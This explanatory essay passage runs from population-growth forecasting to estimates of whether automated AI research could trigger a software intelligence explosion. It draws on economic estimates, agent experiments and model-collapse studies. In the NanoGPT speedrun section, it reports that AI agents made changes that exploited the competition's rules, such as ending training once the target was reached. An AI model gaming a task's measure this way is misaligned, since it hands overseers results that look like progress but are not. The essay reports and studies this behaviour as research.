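Johnson's models of 63 years of black bear counts gave nearly the same forecast for the next year but very different ones for later years. A growth model can therefore forecast well in the short term and still be wrong about where growth ends. Johnson points out a similar problem in economics, where economists still disagree, after almost 2,000 studies, about whether shocks to GDP have permanent effects.

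### Reindeer on St. Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for the crew of a radio station. The crew soon left, and the island had no predators that could control the herd. The biologist David Klein found about 1,350 reindeer there in 1957 and 6,000 in the summer of 1963. When he returned in 1966, there were 42. All but one were female, and the herd later died out.

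*The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the island started with thick mats of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter and which grows back very slowly. By 1963 the herd had eaten almost all of it. Record snow fell that winter, and nearly the whole herd starved. The bones Klein examined had no fat left in the marrow. On this account, the herd overshot because it grew by eating food that had built up before it arrived, and reached a size that the yearly regrowth couldn't support.

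Researchers disagree about whether growth slowed before the crash. Klein estimated from the number of young animals that growth had fallen from 29% a year in 1957 to 17% in 1963. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005) rechecked his figures in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* and concluded that his 1957 ratio of 75 fawns per 100 cows came from an unrepresentative sample, and that the true ratio was about 60 in both 1957 and 1963. The total counts also fit poorly with a gradual slowdown. If growth had declined steadily from 29% to 17%, the herd would have reached only about 4,700 by 1963, not 6,000.

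Miller and colleagues think the winter would have killed most of the herd even if the lichen had been abundant, because the animals couldn't reach it through the snow. Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic lost 83% of its caribou in one winter at a density of 0.03 per square kilometer, about a six-hundredth of that on St. Matthew. Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed the weather and concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut an already stressed herd off from its depleted food supply, according to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*. The weather probably determined when the crash came, but it is harder to say how many reindeer a smaller herd would have lost.

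The headcounts gave little warning, since the herd grew by an average of 28% a year between 1957 and 1963. The condition of the lichen and the animals was a clearer warning. Adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and adult males 43% less, though Miller and colleagues note that this only brought them down to the weight of mainland reindeer. Inspecting the scarce resource can reveal a problem that counting the population misses.

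### A ceiling set too low

In 1920 the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve leveled off at about 197 million people, nearly twice the population at the time. Pearl and Reed worried that readers would reject the theory because this limit seemed too small.

The curve gave 122.4 million for 1930, and the census counted 122.8 million. It gave 148.7 million for 1950, and the census counted 150.7 million. The second match was partly luck. After the low birth rates of the Depression, the population had fallen almost 5 million below the curve by 1940, and the baby boom then brought it back up. By 1960 it was 20 million above the curve. It passed the supposed ceiling in about 1967 and has since passed 340 million.

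Pearl and Reed's method assumed that the forces behind past growth would keep working in the same way. But birth rates rose again after the Second World War, immigration law changed, and farms produced far more food per acre. Pearl and Reed got their population ceiling for the United States by fitting a curve to past growth, and no one had shown that the country couldn't hold more people.

### The equation that reached infinity

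The equation that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in 1960 had no ceiling at all. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and 2026.87 corresponds to November 13, 2026. The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates seemed to be converging. *Time* reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

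The growth rate under this formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
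| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 1.0% |

Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and was below the formula's rate by 1980. But the population had been ahead of the curve, so it took years to fall behind. In 1987, about two decades after growth had started to slow, Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

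A population total can thus stay on or above an accelerating curve for a generation after the acceleration has ended. Growth rates show the change sooner, but they are noisier, and in 1970 they would have suggested that doomsday would come earlier than predicted.

### Why the acceleration happened and why it ended

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration. He assumed that population rises to whatever level technology can feed, and that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast and the population grows twice as fast, which makes growth hyperbolic. This could also explain why each additional person might add more than one place to the carrying capacity, as in the accelerating case of Cohen's model.

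In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, the annual population growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the population had died out. The ranking fits his theory, but it covers only five regions, which differed in much more than size.

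David Roodman applied a similar idea to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Von Foerster's method treats history as a smooth curve with errors around it, while Roodman's model lets chance events have lasting effects. If growth happens to be high in one century, the economy is larger afterward and grows faster. He fitted the model to estimates of world output over 12,000 years, and its median date for infinite output was 2047.

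Roodman did not take the infinity literally. In a version of his model where production uses up natural resources, output can soar and then collapse. The model also cannot represent a permanent end to the acceleration, so it can account for world output growing more slowly since the 1970s than in the 1960s only as bad luck. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early data are too rough to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and industry.

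Death rates fell as the acceleration of human population growth ended, whereas scarcity should have raised them, and the food supply per person has grown. In the mid-1960s there were about 35 births and 13 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, compared with about 16 births and 8 deaths now. The drop in deaths alone would have raised annual growth by half a percentage point, but the drop in births lowered it by almost two. Women had about five children on average then and have a little over two now.

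Scarcity may still have played an indirect part. Housing and schooling are expensive, parents have limited time, and China restricted births by law partly because its leaders feared overpopulation. But birth rates also fell in rich countries with plenty of food and no such laws. Kremer extended his model so that population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are richer. In that version, the prosperity the loop produces eventually slows population growth, which is a negative feedback.

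Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered lower birth rates. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control on population, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one way to achieve it. They expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult.

The population models assumed that people who could feed more children would have them. Models of automated research often similarly assume that a constant share of the added AI capacity goes back into research. But a company could use more of its chips to serve customers, or a government could restrict how the company uses them. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the acceleration would end if research's share of AI capacity fell by just over a fifth each time algorithmic efficiency doubled, even if chips, power and ideas all remained plentiful.

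AI self-improvement may not slow down the way population growth did. Many parents were better off with fewer children, whereas an AI company that cuts its research may lose to its competitors. Factors missing from a growth model can also speed growth up, as the baby boom did in the United States.

AI might reverse the effect of falling birth rates on innovation. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth ended the old acceleration because economic growth then produced fewer additional researchers. If AI can do research, money can buy more researchers without anyone having more children. This would restore much of Kremer's loop, but with a workforce that depends on chips and electricity instead of food.

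## Statistical estimates of returns to AI research

With a fixed stock of chips, fully automated research speeds itself up if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Nobody can measure r for automated research yet. The Jones law has the same exponents whether people or machines do the work, so economists estimate r from human research and assume the estimate will also hold for automated research.

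### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest method needs only two numbers. Under the Jones law, steady growth in research effort eventually makes efficiency grow λ/β times as fast, so:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of E)

If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists compared research effort with results in several industries. In their best-known case, computer chips, density doubled about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but r was still far above 1. Research effort doubled a little over four times in that period while density doubled about 21 times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of research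 effort, was around 5.

For the US economy as a whole, the same economists put r at about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed those data and got 0.25. It also found only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. The two had risen so closely together (a correlation of 0.97) that 67 years of data were about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent years would be.

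### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a quick estimate of 2.4 for r. Fitting a statistical model to all 255 data points gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

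The quick method went wrong because it attributes all progress to growth in effort. A project whose effort never grows also makes progress, especially early on, when there are plenty of easy gains. With an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started from a deliberately vague assumption, centered on 1, that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the data.

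| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, have the only range that lies entirely above 1, but the evidence for it is very thin. A paper on SAT solvers concluded that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The ranges also assume that the Jones law is correct, which can't be tested with one data point per field.

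Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess than on the other four fields because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, prefer computer vision because it relies on deep learning, as today's leading AI systems do. The choice matters because the central estimate for one field is below the threshold and the estimate for the other is above it. Neither field is an exact match. For example, the threshold concerns the cost of running AI workers, while the figure for computer vision measures the cost of training.

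Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates of r by judgment. They think r could be up to twice as high if it includes improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and better software around the model, and perhaps double again if it includes new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments and could pick the easy ideas at each new scale.

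The outcome varies greatly across that range. In Eth and Davidson's illustrations, the first doubling takes a month and AI workers never duplicate each other's work. Under those assumptions, software improves 13-fold in the first year if r is 0.5. If r is 2, the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half months. They give a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if the stock of chips is fixed and people don't prevent it.

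Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated r for language models using two measures of research effort. When they used the number of published papers, the whole 90% range for r was above 1. They also used OpenAI's resources since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute is weighted at two-thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew threefold a year, which implies an r of about 0.96.

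With a fixed stock of chips, only the labor part of research effort can grow. If labor has a weight of one-third and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, the effective r falls to a third of its value, or about 0.32 in the OpenAI case. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. The correction is too large if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and too small if σ is below 1.

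### Can researchers replace chips?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. A company that keeps its costs down shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper, to an extent that depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute.

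Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their σ estimate uses raw research compute. The other uses the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to full scale, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute in its training runs. The table shows the results, with standard errors in parentheses.

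| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

In the main results, labor and compute are strong substitutes in one version and almost perfect complements in the other. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

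The same purchases can give opposite answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, while a laboratory's staff grows tenfold and its training runs and research compute each grow 10,000-fold. Research compute per employee has then risen 1,000-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 3.

The calculation can count near-frontier experiments instead. Each one needs 10,000 times as much compute as before, which makes it 1,000 times as expensive relative to an employee. The laboratory still runs as many as it did at the start, so experiments per employee have fallen only tenfold. A tenfold response to a 1,000-fold change in relative prices gives a σ of one-third.

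Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu say that the raw-compute version has somewhat better data. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate enormously.

The near-frontier version has its own serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the calculation can only reflect changes in staff. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The one-third figure is itself in doubt, since the estimate cited earlier for the same company and year has experiments using nine times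 as much compute as final training runs.

If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for a software explosion. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a very large acceleration. With equal weights on labor and compute, the σ of 0.89 in the table would cap research at more than 300 times today's speed. This value also falls within the range Davidson considers most likely in his Forethought article.

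### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't require knowing σ. They ask how much each improvement in AI has to increase research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Their condition is:

r × (rise in ln E per index point) × (index points per unit of ln A) > 1

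The estimate sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. The last factor, how much the index rises with training compute, is about 6.5 in Epoch AI's data. For the three factors to multiply to at least 1, the middle factor must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

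At the usual pace, efficiency triples in a year, which adds about seven points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points raise it almost threefold, about as much as companies have had to increase it each year to keep progress steady. Better AI would then supply that increase by itself.

To test whether AI has met this condition, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the condition would have required about a ninefold uplift.

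Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from engineers' own estimates in a survey for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes people's output, which is only part of research effort. If labor has a weight of one-third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point.

A higher estimate of efficiency growth would reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they calculate.

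On the other hand, their estimate of r leaves out the compute used to run AI workers, which has recently grown very fast. If research effort has grown more than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The figure of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that better algorithms improve AI as much as an equal increase in training compute, although some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

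The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points added 3.4% each and the last eight added 15% each, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They made this calculation in September 2026, before the November findings about research at Anthropic.

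They also suggest estimating the effect of a point from what companies spend on AI workers. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one more index point has the same effect as adding roughly 15–30% more AI workers. Multiplying this percentage by AI workers' share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. No company publishes this share, but if it is rising, the loop is moving closer to the threshold even if an index point adds no more than before.

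### Why past data can't settle the question

Because researchers, chips, training runs and data all increased over the same years, statistics can't show how much each one contributed to progress. Automation would multiply labor much faster than chips, so forecasts need the effect of labor alone. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers in these estimates came from chips.

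It is also unclear whose work to count. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe a lot to research in computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out such contributions. Ho and Whitfill think that adding universities would slow the measured growth of research effort. If measured effort doubled each year instead of growing 3.2-fold, r would be about 1.6 instead of 0.96.

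The staff counts are rough even within one company, because Whitfill and Wu's data don't separate researchers from operations and product staff. This doesn't matter if researchers' share of staff stays constant, but it may well have changed as laboratories became businesses with many customers. For several companies, Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate wages from job postings and salary websites.

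Researchers may also move into a field because it is making progress, which would make their work look more productive than it is. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort but doesn't otherwise affect progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish and didn't find a convincing one.

Even perfect estimates might not apply to automated research, because the workforce could grow far faster than it ever has and its members could get smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that smarter workers could make r higher, because they might be far more productive, or lower, because intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

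### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Because the budgets are random, a difference in results can't come from better researchers attracting more compute.

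Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that varies labor as well as compute, much as ecologists add nitrogen, phosphorus or both in field trials. If doubling staff or compute alone barely helps but doubling both helps a lot, the two are complements. A company could make the experiment cheaper by using AI workers instead of people. It could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress in each case, which would be cheaper still, but their answers would only be informed guesses.

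Ho and Whitfill also want to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. They propose measuring how much progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely, though AI might also learn to produce better data.

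Testing whether an improvement works at the scale of the largest models requires training a model of that size, and few organizations have enough chips to do it.

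## Controlled experiments on automated research and machine-made data

Most published experiments on automated research use small models, some of which take only minutes to train. These experiments can't establish what would work at the largest scale, but they show how soon AI agents stop finding improvements. Other small experiments show what happens to models trained on model-written text.

### Why a second agent adds little

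Many models of the self-improvement loop assume that twice as many AI workers do twice as much research, apart from some duplication. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a case in which they do far less. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents work more cheaply but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is:

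q × e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − q) × e^(−uH)

Here q is the share of apples that agents can reach, H and M are the amounts spent on people and machines, and u and v are the rates at which people and machines, respectively, find apples. Spending on either uses up the apples that agents can reach, but only spending on people uses up the rest.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money (per $1,000, u = 0.1 for people and v = 0.5 for agents). The table shows the share that people and agents would each pick working alone.

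| Spending | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 37% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

People catch up with agents at a spend of about $4,400, when each has achieved 36% of the available gains. Another $4,400 adds 23 percentage points for people but only 4 for agents, because agents have almost exhausted the gains they can reach. Two agents therefore achieve less than two people, even though one agent can match one person for a week.

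A company with these costs should switch to people even earlier, after spending about $2,000 on agents. By then agents have picked a quarter of the apples. That would have cost about $2,900 with people, so the company has saved $900, but people then pick the rest at the same percentage rate as before. If this account is right, each new model brings a jump in progress, not a lasting acceleration, though frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth curve.

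Cunningham and Shetty also let the apples make the next generation of agents taller. The loop then sustains itself if each apple picked raises the agents' reach enough to expose more than one new apple. Cohen's population model has a similar condition, in which each person must make room for more than one other. But apples may be dense at one height and sparse at another. A bare stretch could stall the loop, even with plenty of apples above it, until people had picked enough of those higher apples to raise the agents' reach past the gap.

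### What agents found in a training competition

METR, the research organization behind the time-horizon measure, has tried to find the point at which people overtake real agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the experiment, agents found improvements cheaply at first but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

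The task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. To estimate the cost of human progress, the experimenters interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to judge how many hours each record had taken. The result was about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speedup.

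That cost barely changed while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, as if ideas were not getting harder to find. The two contributors said good ideas were getting scarcer but their own tools and intuition had improved. The cost had been lower early in the competition, at about $200 for a 1% speedup, when people mostly brought in methods from elsewhere. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind those borrowed methods.

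Six AI models then worked on a version of the code from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when the experimenters timed them again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. The newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, up to a few thousand dollars, so the gain from each extra dollar fell as spending rose.

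People overtook GPT-5.5 at about $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at about $3,300. These amounts are less reliable than the order of the models because they depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The figure for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' changes but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs". Other changes exploited the rules, such as by ending training as soon as the model reached the target. The best human contributions were more fundamental, such as Muon, a training method that cut training time by 21% in 2024 and that developers have since used for models with a trillion parameters.

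The experiment may understate what agents can do. Experiments took 70–90% of the money, probably because the setup was wasteful, although cheaper experiments would not have raised the largest speedup by much. Other agents had already contributed to the code, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. The agents also worked without people, and a person with an agent may do better than either alone. In two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to another small training program, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already worked on by hand. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they made training 11% faster. Stronger models have also come out since these tests.

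If the pattern holds, more efficient algorithms would do less to sustain the loop. They let a company run more AI workers on the same chips, but extra workers add little once they have found the same easy improvements. The loop would then depend on each new model being more capable, not just more efficient. The simplest form of the Jones law for automated research would lose its main assumption, that effort grows in proportion to efficiency.

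### Gains that grow with scale

The NanoGPT model is tiny by current standards, and some improvements help much more in large models. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the compute of an old one to reach the same result in a small training run, but only a twentieth in a run ten times larger. A company that moves from the small run to the large one doubles its algorithmic efficiency relative to the old method without inventing anything new.

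In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold. They replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer arrived in 2017, but the components together delivered only 7.9.

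They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. If this trend continues up to about 10²² calculations, the trend level of training compute for notable models in 2023, a transformer would need 352 times less. A better balance between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale together contribute a factor of only about 2.6.

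These factors multiply to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. Better data or errors in the extrapolation might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between this total and the earlier estimate.

How fast efficiency seems to grow therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same current design. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Epoch AI points out that gains that come only from larger training runs also inflate estimates of r.

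The consequence for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips could be severe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. Doubling the compute as well would allow four times the original capability. In this case, better algorithms can raise capability only up to a limit set by compute.

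The measured effect is less extreme. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier and higher set of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, rather than about every 7, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations. Almost all of that slower progress came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

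Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to find with small experiments, where the most valuable ones may look unremarkable. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate in which only near-frontier experiments count and compute is a tight bottleneck. Muon is a counterexample, since it came from one of the smallest training tasks in the field. Forethought adds that large runs make valuable ideas easier to recognize. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so companies with more compute need less insight to spot what works.

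Software gains may not need more compute. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those the methods worth looking for. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI workers with a fixed stock of chips might look for such algorithms, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

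The speedrun gives this reply some support. Its hardware and target never change, yet training became about 30 times faster in two years. But part of the speedup came from software that uses the chips better, and part from methods that people had developed elsewhere with more compute. Epoch AI suspects that large gains without more training compute are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. But it also notes that AI kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, and attributes this mainly to better data.

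The extrapolation is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the figure for 2023 extends the trend more than 100,000-fold. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The experiments didn't cover data or reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

Forethought thinks scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely if it starts later, because each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile. AI workers with far more chips than exist today might then find new easy ideas, though we can infer very little about those ideas from past data.

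### Choosing what to work on

In the speedrun, ideas are judged by how much time they save. Agents have also done well on other research where the measure of success was settled in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems with language models, including deception and flattery, along with public benchmarks that measure them. The agents had to find training methods and data that reduced each problem without much loss of general ability.

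The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat ones based on experienced researchers' ideas, and giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help. A shortage of human judgment did not limit this kind of work, but people had already made the important decisions about which failures matter and how to score them.

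Judging proposals before anyone has run the experiment seems to be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guess.

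A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance because, by the reader's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have produced better results, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right. Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions is more favorable to its models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

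Weak judgment slows the loop more as ideas become easier to produce. Suppose that one in ten proposals would work and that a company can test 100 a month. If agents write 100 proposals, the company can test them all, so judgment makes no difference and 10 succeed. If agents write 800, a judge has to choose which 100 to test. Suppose the judge does this in three knockout rounds, comparing two proposals at a time. A judge who guesses still gets 10 successes. One who picks a good idea over a bad one 60% of the time gets about 16, and one who does so 77% of the time gets about 31.

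When there are more proposals than experiments can test, better judgment about which to test has much the same effect as more compute for experiments. Poor judgment slows research but doesn't stop it. AI progress could also weaken this limit, because if a model learned to judge well, every copy of it would too.

### Models that learn from models

Agents can also produce training data, which could supplement the limited stock of human text. But machine-made data can do harm if nothing corrects its errors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported an experiment in *Nature* in which each generation of a small language model trained on text generated by the previous one. The first generation trained on Wikipedia articles. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was much smaller when the researchers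 kept 10% of the original text in every round.

Rare information disappears first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual fact, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't reproduce the fact, so every later generation loses it too. Common patterns take up a growing share of the text.

Some organisms similarly poison themselves with their own waste. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and in wine the alcohol usually stops it growing at around 15%, even if there is sugar left. Likewise, as more model-generated text is published, more of it ends up in the data that later models learn from.

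A company that trains models on machine-made data can also keep its old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what difference this makes in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model, they showed that if each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows by the same amount every time, so it is ten times as large after ten generations. If the new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size. They found the same contrast in small language models, image generators and models of molecules.

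In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setup, new data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. Human data make up only a tenth of the total after ten generations, and their share keeps shrinking, yet the error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller part of the total and its errors count for less. Keeping old data prevents a collapse, but it doesn't by itself make a model better than the one that generated the new data.

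Machine-made data can also be useful for training. In one early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the training compute. This reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't extend them, because the small model learned from a more capable one. For a model to surpass the best existing one, its training data need information from a source other than that model.

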